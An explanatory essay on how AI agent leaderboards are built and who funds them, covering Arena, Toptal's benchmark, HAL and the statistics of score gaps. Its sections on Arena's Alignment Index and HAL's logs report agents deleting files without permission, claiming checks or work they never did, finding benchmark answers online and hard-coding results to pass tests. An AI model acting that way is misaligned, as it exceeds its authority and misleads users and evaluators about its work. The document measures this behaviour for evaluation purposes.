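# Ranking AI agents by measured performance, and the independence of the rankers

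## What a ranking of AI agents is and who produces it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for instance to repair a program or change an airline booking. A leaderboard is a published table that orders agents by score. A ranker is the organisation or network that produces the table, and developers are the companies and groups whose models or agents appear in it.

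Buyers consult leaderboards when they choose a product, and developers cite them in advertising. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their places on Arena, a commercial leaderboard, when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Many rankers rely on the developers they rank for fees, free use of models, or early access to unreleased systems. That reliance has started an argument about who should do the ranking, which depends partly on how a rank is produced.

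### From a task to a place in the table

Most agent leaderboards are based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Toptal, which runs a network of freelance engineers, published a benchmark of 100 programming tasks in November 2026. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow one entrant, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, from start to finish.

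A task starts as a ticket, a short request for a change to a piece of software, written by an engineer who knows that software. The median ticket has 148 words. The engineer attaches a private reference solution, which typically alters several hundred lines. To act on the ticket, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and a working loop. Here the scaffold gave Claude a command line and a file editor, ran each command in a sealed copy of the project, returned the output and let Claude choose its next step, up to a limit of 1,000 steps.

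The test harness is the software a ranker uses to run agents on tasks, record what they do and collect scores. Toptal took its scaffold and harness from the same platform. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, kept the two separate so that one model could be tested with several scaffolds. The scaffold affected scores on a web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

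When a run ends, a grader decides whether the agent did the task. A grader can be code, an AI model or a person. Toptal's graders are mostly code, and each checks a list of criteria. Each criterion has a weight *w* and earns a score *c* between 0 and 1, and the run's score is the sum of *w·c* over all criteria. However, a run that misses an essential requirement cannot score above a cap, for example 0.60. A run that breaks a rule no maintainer would waive, such as not changing the project's own tests, scores zero.

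Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so the harness ran every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5's score on a task is the mean of its five runs, and its benchmark score, the mean over the 100 tasks, is 67.3%. It ranks first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63.7% and the next model at 46.5%.

Other reasonable rules would have changed that result. Claude completely solved 47 tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five attempts and Claude only 9, so a ranker who valued consistency most would have put GPT-6 Astra first. Toptal also discarded and repeated runs that hit the step or output limit, which happened to 27 of Claude's runs and none of GPT-6 Astra's. If Toptal had scored those 27 runs as zeros, Claude would have lost about 3.6 points, its entire lead, assuming the repeats were average runs.

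A rank applies to a whole configuration, which according to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) includes the model, scaffold, tools, prompts, stopping rule, grader and budget. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a ranking would hold up under fresh conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across 22 benchmarks, the estimates were 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models considered apart from their scaffolds. A model's rank is therefore a less reliable guide for a buyer who plans to use it inside different software.

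Some leaderboards have no fixed tasks. On Arena, for example, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into one rating per system. When systems have taken different tests, a ranker can fit an item response model, which estimates each system's ability and each test's difficulty together.

### What a gap of six points means

Suppose two agents attempt the same 50 tasks once each. Agent A solves 30 (60%) and agent B solves 27 (54%). Fifty is a realistic number, since two of the nine benchmarks on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) have exactly that many tasks. On one of them, an airline customer-service test, HAL lists the top three scores as 56%, 56% and 54%, so a single task separates first place from third.

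Think of the 50 tasks as a random draw from all the tasks of that sort. A different draw would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that an agent either passes or fails, where *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of tasks:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, for agent A and also about 7 for agent B. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values consistent with the measured score, given the limited number of tasks. It extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from about 46% to 74% for A and from 40% to 68% for B.

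The order of the two agents depends on the difference between them, which has a standard error of its own. If the two scores varied independently, the squares of their errors would add up:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² ) ≈ 10 points

The interval for the 6-point gap then runs from −13 to +25, so B could easily be the better agent. At these success rates, a ranker would need roughly 520 tasks for the interval around a 6-point gap to exclude zero.

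That calculation ignores something useful, which is that both agents faced the same tasks. An unlucky draw of hard tasks pulls both scores down together and leaves the gap between them much as it was. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference task by task. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks, the error becomes:

SE(paired) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ·SE(A)·SE(B) )

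If both agents solve 24 of the tasks, A alone solves 6, B alone solves 3, and neither solves the other 17, the standard error drops from 10 points to 6 and the interval narrows to between −6 and +18. With this pattern, about 190 tasks would be enough to tell the agents apart. Fifty are still too few, and would be even if A had solved every task B solved and three more.

Pairing helps only to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both agents. In Toptal's benchmark, the scores of the two leaders, Claude and GPT-6 Astra, have a correlation of just 0.42. Claude did better on 53 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 41, and the paired interval for Claude's 3.6-point lead runs from −1.4 to +9.7. Because that interval includes zero, Vrdoljak and colleagues treat the two as tied. More runs of the same tasks would hardly have narrowed the interval, because variation between runs accounts for at most 2 points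 of uncertainty in any model's score, while the choice of tasks accounts for 3 to 5.5.

Comparing every entry in a table raises the risk of mistaking luck for a real difference, because ten entries form 45 pairs and a few of those will look different by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. Huang took the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, gave each software project equal weight and required a lead of at least 2 points. Huang could not settle 39 of the 45 pairs from the data. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons, every pair's interval included zero. This is compatible with the high reliability that Hardy and colleagues report for combinations of model and scaffold,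 since a benchmark can separate strong systems from weak ones very well without settling the order of those closest together at the top.

### Who publishes rankings, and who pays

Developers publish comparisons themselves, in technical reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Hardy and colleagues note that agent benchmarks now appear regularly in these publications. Governments also evaluate models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates models on blind test data, which the developers have not seen.

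| Kind of ranker | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tables | System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic | The developer |
| Commercial platforms | Arena | AI developers and other businesses that buy evaluations; venture investors |
| Universities and non-profits | HAL, at Princeton University | Foundations and university funds; OpenAI and Google give free model use |
| Decentralised networks | Bittensor, a blockchain network whose validators score competing AI services | The network, in newly issued tokens |
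| Public bodies | NIST's evaluation programme | US taxpayers |

Some kinds of rankers are more active than others in ranking agents. HAL has paused adding new models while its team works on measures of reliability. NIST's programme evaluates models, and its evaluations do not necessarily lead to a public ranking of agents.

### Financial, editorial and operational independence

A developer can influence a ranker without paying it, so knowing who pays a ranker is not enough to judge its independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Its conditions also fit rankers in general. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit research group Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's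 *Governance* page.

Financial independence means that the evaluator takes no money from the developer. The letter's standard is somewhat weaker. It rules out ownership by a leading AI company, other significant business with one, and payment that depends on the findings, but it would allow an ordinary fee. Editorial independence means that the developer does not control what the evaluator publishes. Under the letter, a company could redact only for a limited time and only to protect such things as security, privacy and trade secrets. Operational independence means that the developer does not control the evaluator's access to the systems. It is the hardest to secure, since the developer owns them.

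METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, is more independent of AI developers in its funding than in its access to their models. Donations fund it, so no developer pays its salaries. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. A company that disliked a METR report could decline the next assessment, though it could not cut off METR's donations. The free tokens are also worth money, so METR's financial independence is not quite complete.

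In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations that the Forum issued in December 2025, has no remedy for an evaluator's incentive to be lenient in the hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman also raises the standard's treatment of competitors. AEF-1 prohibits financial control by the company under evaluation, but only requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator. This gap is serious for a ranker because one developer can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

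### Auditing an agent and auditing a ranking

An audit is a check of a claim or process against a stated standard by someone other than its author. In debates about AI, the word usually means checking a system or its developer, for example to see whether an agent is as safe as the company claims or whether the company follows its own security rules. This kind of auditor needs access to the system and the people who run it.

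Checking a ranking requires the ranker's records. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed parts of two public leaderboards from their published files without running any agents. On the airline test mentioned above, one of HAL's scaffolds often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, so only about half of its attempts were graded. The harness recorded the rest as failures. An audit of the agent might well have missed this because the fault was in how the scaffold and the grading code interacted.

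A ranking can also be checked without recalculating it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examines nine HAL configurations for contamination, the possibility that agents had seen the tasks or answers beforehand. Two of its authors assessed the evidence separately, agreed on 90 of 117 judgements, and settled the other 27 by discussion. Another auditor could reasonably have made some of the judgements differently.

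### Five positions and four questions

Defenders of commercial platforms argue that a business with paying customers, including developers, can afford to test new systems as fast as they appear. Supporters of university and non-profit rankings prefer a third party that publishes its test code and records, which is how Princeton University's *About HAL* describes its own leaderboard. Advocates of decentralised networks want many separate validators to score agents under public rules, so that no single owner can be bought or pressured. The signatories of the Forum's letter hold that outsiders need the same access as senior employees to judge a developer's systems, and they ask developers to grant it. Others want the law to require audits and give public bodies the power to test, because developers can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily.

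Much of this disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- Do published ranks survive when someone recalculates them, or changes the tasks and the scoring rule within reason?
- Do they have predictive validity, which is to say, does a high rank on a test forecast good performance on different tasks or in real use?
- Does favoured access move a developer up the table? The main worry is pre-release testing, in which a developer tries unreleased models on a ranker's platform, usually under code names, and collects data that its rivals lack.
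- Do rankers who take developers' money reach different findings from those who do not?

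## The case for commercial rankings that developers help to pay for

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in April 2025, and now sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. Supporters argue that a good ranking needs more tasks from real users than grants could pay for, and that developers will pay because they need the results themselves.

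Their case starts with the weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) argued that contamination begins as soon as a benchmark appears, that developers tune their models to it, and that no business would rely on a developer's evaluation of its own system. Midha was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in Arena. In October 2026 Arena argued that fixed benchmarks also stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, so the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in actual use, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's latest funding by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

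Arena's visitors bring their own tasks, which developers cannot study in advance, and judge the answers in return for free use of leading models. By June 2026, Arena (2026) had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected 82 million votes. Paying people for that many judgements would be expensive. Sacra's investment research note *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts the price of professionals who grade model answers at $60 to $200 an hour at Mercor, which supplies them to developers. At one minute per vote, Arena's total would take about 1.4 million hours and cost $82 million at the lower rate. This compares only the volume of judgements, not their quality, because Arena does not select its visitors for expertise.

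Supporters also point to rules that separate the ranking from sales. When LMArena launched its paid service in September 2025, it promised in *AI Evaluations* to keep the leaderboard free to read and to evaluate all released models by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. Under the listing rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers pay no fee for released models. Once Arena starts testing a released model, it does not stop, and it publishes the score, so a customer cannot hide a poor result for a product already on sale. The looser rules for pre-release testing let developers try several variants and see the results in private, which critics say favours the largest developers.

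Finally, supporters argue that rankers have a commercial interest in staying honest. Developers value a high rank because buyers trust it, so a rank would soon lose its value if the ranker were known to sell places. This is a good reason to expect that Arena does not take bribes, but a weaker reason to expect that its choices of method never favour a customer, because buyers would struggle to notice a small bias. The argument also depends on customers having an alternative to Arena. Its only direct rival, Yupp, closed in March 2026, as The Next Web reported.

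### Turning votes into ratings

Arena calls each comparison of two anonymous answers a "battle", and most of its leaderboards rank models by the votes in these battles. In the Bradley–Terry model, each AI model has a rating *R*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Arena's software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The number 400 is a convention borrowed from chess. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

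Suppose A's rating is 70 points above B's. Then 10^(−70/400) is about 0.67, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.67, or 60%. Users would still prefer B's answer four times in ten. If a third model, C, is another 70 points below B, the formula gives A a 69% chance of beating C, even if the two have never been compared. A ranker can therefore place many models in one table without testing every pair. The formula assumes that one number describes each model well enough, which may not hold if A is better at code and C at poetry. Arena publishes separate rankings by subject and occupation, which reduce this problem.

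The gaps at the top are much smaller than 70 points. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings of 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The 22-point gap between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's means users would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 53% of the time.

Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually waits for more. With exactly 1,000 votes, all against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 22 points to each side, as much as the entire gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Narrowing it to 5 points on each side would take nearly 19,000 votes. LMArena therefore introduced a "rank spread" beside each rank, which shows the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow.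 A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own.

More votes do not help if something other than quality influences them. In March 2026 Arena began to turn 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles came from longer and harder conversations, but they had two biases, which Arena corrected in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Voters favoured the answer on the left of the screen, and they favoured a model from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Without a correction, a developer whose models people often choose for ordinary chats could have gained from that popularity alone.

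Arena corrected both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. One way to write the result is to replace the rating gap in the formula with:

gap = (R_A − R_B) + b + g·s

Here A is the model on the left, *b* is the advantage of that position in the converted chats, and *g* is the advantage of sharing a developer with the earlier turns. The value of *s* is 1 if only A shares that developer, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The software estimates *b*, *g* and the ratings together from the votes. If *g* were 20 points, two equally good models would split the vote 53 to 47 in favor of the one that shared a developer with the earlier turns, when the other did not. The correction would attribute that difference to *g* and leave the two ratings equal. This works only for biases that someone has noticed and can describe. Other filters have to deal with deliberate vote manipulation.

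### Ranking agents from real sessions

Votes on pairs of answers suit short replies better than long jobs. In June 2026 Arena opened Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on people's use of its free agent service. During one week visitors set 160,480 tasks there, Arena (2026) reported. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, looking things up 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. The ranking uses no battles. It works in four steps:

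1. Arena assigns each new session to a model at random. The model becomes the orchestrator, which means that it decides which tools to call. The user does not find out which model it is, even at the end.
2. Arena records the session and derives an outcome for each of several "signals", which are measures of how the work went.
3. For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse each model did than the average model.
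4. Arena averages these estimates over all signals, giving each signal the same weight.

The first version had five signals. Confirmed Success used the last approve or disapprove button the user pressed during a task. Praise vs Complaint counted explicit praise and complaints in the user's messages. Steerability measured whether the agent's fix satisfied a user who had just corrected it. Bash Recovery counted the attempts the agent needed to get back to a working command after a command-line error. Tool Hallucination penalised calls to tools that did not exist.

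For step 3, Arena uses this estimate of the effect of model *m*:

effect(m) = [ Σ w·Y over sessions with m / Σ w over sessions with m ] − [ Σ w·Y over all sessions / Σ w over all sessions ]

*Y* is the outcome of a session, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weight *w* is *q/p*, where *p* is the probability that Arena would assign the model to that session and *q* is what the probability would have been if every model had an equal chance. The first bracket is the model's average and the second is the average for all models. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

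An example with three models and 100 sessions shows why the weights matter. Suppose A is new, so Arena assigns it 50 sessions, while B gets 30 and C gets 20. With three models, *q* is 1/3, so the weight for A's sessions is (1/3)/0.5, or about 0.67.

| Model | Sessions | Weight | Tasks completed | Effect on completion | Successful corrections | Effect on corrections | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
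| A | 50 | 0.67 | 80% | +20 | 50% | −10 | +5 |
| B | 30 | 1.11 | 60% | 0 | 70% | +10 | +5 |
| C | 20 | 1.67 | 40% | −20 | 60% | 0 | −10 |

The weights make each model count for a third of the average completion rate, which is 60%, so A is 20 points above average. A plain average over the 100 sessions would be 66%, because half of them went to the best model, and A's advantage would be only 14 points. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, all released models have roughly equal chances of selection, with adjustments, so the real weights should usually be less extreme than these.

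A and B tie in this example. If the ranker had counted completion twice, A would have won by 10 points to 3.3. The data do not determine how much a completed task should count relative to a successful correction, so the ranker has to decide.

The main strength of this method is random assignment, which spreads easy and hard tasks evenly across the models. If people with easy tasks always chose one model and people with hard tasks another, the success rates would partly reflect the tasks. The number of sessions also helps. Arena had 128,244 that week and 18 models in its first table, or about 7,100 sessions per model. If every session produced a success or a failure, the standard error of a model's success rate would be about 0.6 percentage points, compared with the 7 points calculated earlier for a single run of 50 tasks. The true error is larger because a user who presses neither button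 gives no verdict.

In the first table, GPT-5.5 ranked first at 10.7 points above average, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.5 above, and Grok 4.3 came last at 25.1 below. Arena tested all the models in its own scaffold. The published method can also estimate the effects of tools, system prompts and other components, but in June Arena varied only the orchestrator. In September 2026 Arena compared 21 combinations of model and scaffold for programming and found that the scaffold could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. A buyer who uses a different scaffold may therefore pay much more or less per task than Arena's users do.

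Arena's assignment of models also has an exception. According to Arena's help page of November 2026, the system may switch to another model if a reply seems likely to fail and break the session. The switch helps the user, but it could hide some of the first model's failures unless Arena still counts them against that model.

### How the signals changed in autumn 2026

Two of the original signals undermined the benefit of random assignment because they used only the parts of sessions where something had already gone wrong. For example, model X might make ten mistakes in 100 turns and repair eight of them after the user complains, while model Y makes two and repairs one. The original Steerability signal would give X 80% and Y 50%, although Y made far fewer mistakes.

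Arena changed Steerability on 30 September. It now judges every turn it can, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time and loses more for repeated corrections than for one it resolves immediately. On 12 October Arena made a similar change to Bash Recovery and renamed it Bash Reliability. The score now depends on failures per command, so a session without errors counts in the model's favour. Arena also began detecting failures with an AI judge instead of simple rules, because the rules had mistaken some correct tests and empty searches for errors and had missed errors that other commands concealed. Many models changed position as a result.

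A larger revision followed on 18 November, according to *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, which collects software companies' announcements. Arena retired Tool Hallucination because leading models now rarely call tools that do not exist. It renamed Confirmed Success to Task Completion but still measures it the same way. It also named the headline ranking the Agent Arena Index and added six narrower indexes for areas such as coding and tool use. Of the five signals from June, only Praise vs Complaint still had its original name and definition.

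The November revision also changed the zero point. Until then, a strong new entrant raised the average and lowered every other model's score. In the toy example, a fourth model that completed every task would raise the average from 60% to 70% and cut A's effect from +20 to +10, although A had not changed. Arena now measures scores against a fixed set of established models, which makes scores from different months easier to compare.

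In early December the index covered 76 models. Arena gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 1,432, 73 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The scores look like Bradley–Terry ratings but come from the estimate of effects, so a 73-point lead does not mean a 60% chance of winning. The page also lists the median cost of a task, which was $11.57 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.08 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that scored 1,238. Few fixed benchmarks could supply such figures for work that people wanted done.

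### The Alignment Index

An agent can please its user and still do something it should not have done. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compared 27 models over about 90,000 sessions and counted three kinds of failure. An unauthorised action is one that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. In a false attribution, the agent attributes to the user something the record contradicts, such as a choice the user never made. In a deceptive completion, the agent claims to have finished work that it has not finished. Arena's examples included agents that deleted files without permission and agents that reported checks they never ran.

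According to Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary table, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

The first version relied on users to object when something went wrong, a serious limitation here because a user who believes a false report of success has no reason to complain. Arena changed the procedure on 17 November. AI judges from several developers now read each sampled session in full, including the agent's tool use, and Arena records a failure only if most of them agree.

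If three judges each misjudged 10% of sessions and their mistakes were independent, the majority would misjudge only 2.8%. The real improvement is probably smaller, since AI models tend to make some of the same mistakes. Using several developers' models also limits the influence of any judge that favours its own developer. Arena found in September that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

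Arena also tightened its definitions. The judges now record an unauthorised action if a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled and the agent schedules it. They record a deceptive completion if a user asks for slides that cover all of their notes and the agent delivers seven of eight points without mentioning the omission. Some readers would call the second case careless rather than deceptive, so the category's name may imply more intent than the test can establish.

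Measured failure rates rose for most models after the change. Arena reported that the order stayed broadly the same among models in both versions, which suggests that the definition affects the ranking less than it affects the rates. But a company that wants to know how often an agent will act without permission needs the rate, which depends heavily on Arena's definition.

### Who pays Arena

Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 for developers and other businesses. Customers get detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. Sacra reports that developers pay according to the number of battles. Open-weight projects and non-profits can negotiate lower prices.

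By December 2025 the service was earning income at a rate of $30 million a year, and in June 2026 the rate reached $100 million. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena's future income is less certain than that of a company with long subscriptions. According to The Next Web, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training. This suggests that developers buy from Arena partly to improve their models, which supports Arena's position that they are not paying for places in the rankings. His remark does not show whether the data they buy raise a model's rank.

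Arena's investors expect it to grow much more. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement from Cooley, the law firm that advised it. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, about 31 times the June run rate. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round. To justify that valuation, Arena will have to sell far more evaluations, and leading developers are among its most obvious customers. The investment pays for more testing, but it also gives Arena a stronger reason to keep those customers happy.

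Arena now also offers a product, Max, that competes in its own ranking. Max is a router, a program that chooses which AI model handles each request. In October Arena advertised a new version that matched leading models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost. Arena is therefore measuring its own product against its customers' products, which is a conflict of interest even if no developer influences the result.

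### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a second commercial ranker, runs models on fixed benchmarks itself rather than depending on a crowd of voters. It combines the scores into its Intelligence Index. The January 2026 version used ten benchmarks in four equally weighted groups (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability). The agents group included a customer-service test and a set of tasks from real occupations. For the occupational tasks, an AI judge compared pairs of results without knowing which models had produced them.

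The company sells subscriptions to businesses that want advice on choosing and running models, and it sells private tests to AI companies. Its founders say that nobody pays for a place in the public index. They also say that they test through accounts without the company's name, so that developers cannot recognise it and serve it a better model than ordinary customers get.

Artificial Analysis sells to buyers of AI as well as developers, so a biased index would hurt some of its customers. Its fixed tests are easier to repeat than Arena's sessions, but developers can prepare for them. Like Arena, it has to decide what to include and how much each part should count.

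### What outsiders can check

A ranker that chooses its own signals can change the order of the table without changing any results. In response, Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and since July 2025 it has logged changes to its method in a public changelog. Arena concludes that anyone can audit its leaderboard. That is partly true, and more so for the ratings based on votes than for the ranking of agents.

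An outsider can use the code and the released votes to fit the Bradley–Terry model again. They can look for arithmetic errors, remove the corrections for position and shared developer, or leave out a group of votes and see whether the order changes. They cannot establish whether the released votes resemble the ones Arena did not release. Arena also removes votes from users with unusual patterns and from battles in which a model's response revealed its identity. These filters are reasonable, but an outsider would also need the discarded votes to check them.

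For agents, the public page gives a score for each signal, so readers can apply their own priorities. In early December GPT-6 Astra was fifth on Task Completion and seventh overall, which may be useful to a buyer who cares mainly about finished work. Checking those scores is harder, because someone would have to read the sessions and judge again whether a user was satisfied or an agent had caused an error, and they could do so only for sessions that Arena chose to release. Arena's written definitions also do not always make clear what it measured. Its help page of 18 November described Bash Reliability in one place as a count of errors the agent caused, and in another as the number of retries after an error, a definition Arena had dropped in October.

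The changelog also cannot show whether commercial interests influenced a decision. When Arena changed Steerability, it explained that the newest leading models needed fewer corrections and that the old score gave them no credit for this. That was a real flaw, but Arena could also expect the change to help the newest models, whose developers are potential customers. Comparing old and new scores for the same sessions would at least show who gained and by how much. For both Steerability and Bash Reliability, Arena promised to release past scores recalculated under the new definitions "soon".

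## The case for university and non-profit rankings with published test code

Supporters of university and non-profit rankings think a ranker should sell nothing to the developers it ranks. They also think it should publish its test code, the cost of each run and a log of what the agent did, so that anyone with enough time can check the result. Checking one of Arena's agent scores, by contrast, requires session records that Arena may not have released. Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder to scrutinise or build on. Open tasks and tools also save work for the next evaluator, who can spend the time on expert knowledge and validation.

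Princeton's HAL applies these ideas to agents. Two philanthropies, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, fund it along with three Princeton programmes. No developer is a customer, but HAL has received free model use from OpenAI and Google, and some of its authors work at Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

### One harness for nine benchmarks

Before HAL, published scores were often impossible to compare. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to rank models on nine benchmarks, but found only two on which anyone had run four or more of those models with the same scaffold (the software around the model). On the other seven, a gap between two models could easily have come from a difference in scaffolds.

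HAL's harness makes such comparisons much easier. A scaffold only has to supply one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness handles everything else, and runs the tasks on hundreds of rented machines at once. A set of tests that used to take weeks now takes hours, as does connecting a new benchmark, which used to take one person up to a week.

The published results cover 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Most benchmarks came with a scaffold written for that kind of task. On three of them, the team also tested its own general-purpose scaffold to see how much accuracy a buyer gives up by using one scaffold for every task. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11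 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general scaffold was usually cheaper.

### Cost beside accuracy

HAL lists the dollar cost of each entry next to its accuracy. To explain why, Princeton University asks what a 1% lead in accuracy means if the agent costs ten times as much.

For each benchmark, HAL also draws a Pareto frontier, a line through the agents that give the best accuracy for a given budget. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, while the most expensive model was on it for only one. An agent with poor accuracy can be on the frontier if no other agent costs as little, so a buyer who needs a high success rate still has to check the accuracy figures.

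Some agents with similar scores differed greatly in cost. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171 with one scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577 with another. The costs are approximate because HAL had counted some of them twice, as Liu later found. Even if that error doubled Claude's cost and left GPT-5's unchanged, Claude would still have cost more than four times as much.

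HAL also tested whether models are more accurate when they reason for longer before acting. The team compared two levels of reasoning effort for four models, across several scaffolds and benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong, because the 21 include any comparisons in which accuracy was equal. Many of the differences could also be due to chance, since some of the benchmarks have only 50 tasks. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant an allowance of only 4,096 tokens. The results are a good reason not to assume that extra reasoning improves accuracy, but they do not show that it reduces it.

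### What the logs contained

A log can show how an agent got its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs during a test. They also want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision. Without those, a reader may be unable to tell an agent's failure from a grader's mistake.

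HAL's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for people to read. The team therefore used Docent, a program in which language models search logs for behaviour that a researcher has described. They then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This check catches false alarms but does not show how many cases Docent missed.

The main search covered 1,634 logs from three benchmarks. In eight cases an agent found the correct answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so some failures may not have been the agent's fault.

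The logs also showed that agents with equal scores can behave very differently. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. A benchmark gives such an agent a zero, the same score as one that stops and admits it cannot finish, although a customer would much prefer the second.

One of the most useful discoveries was a mistake in the team's own tests. A scaffold for the airline benchmark, taken from the benchmark's official code, included real test tasks among its worked examples. The team withdrew the results, even though it had already paid for the runs.

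Outsiders can search the logs too. Hardy and colleagues reused 29,923 of HAL's runs to study how reliable its rankings are. Repeating those runs would have cost them tens of thousands of dollars. Although HAL encrypts the files to keep scrapers from collecting the answers for training data, it publishes a script that decrypts them. Publication makes checking possible, but openness "does not perform the audit", as Liu puts it, and an error can stay in public view until someone looks for it.

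### Measuring reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), part of the same Princeton group, use twelve metrics to measure four properties that accuracy tables leave out: consistency (whether an agent does the same thing each time), robustness (whether it copes with small changes), predictability (whether it can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety (whether it avoids serious damage when it does fail).

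One of the twelve, outcome consistency, is simple enough to work through. If *p* is the share of attempts in which an agent solves a task, and *T* is the number of tasks, then:

consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents attempt 50 tasks five times each. Agent A solves 30 tasks every time and never solves the other 20. Its *p* is 1 or 0 for every task, so every term in the sum is 1 and its consistency is 1. Agent B solves every task in three attempts out of five, so its *p* is 0.6 and its consistency is (0.2)², or 0.04. Both agents are 60% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to give A, while B may fail at any task.

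The formula also gives a perfect consistency score to an agent that fails every task. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Another reason, Rabanser and colleagues suggest, is that larger models can attempt a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

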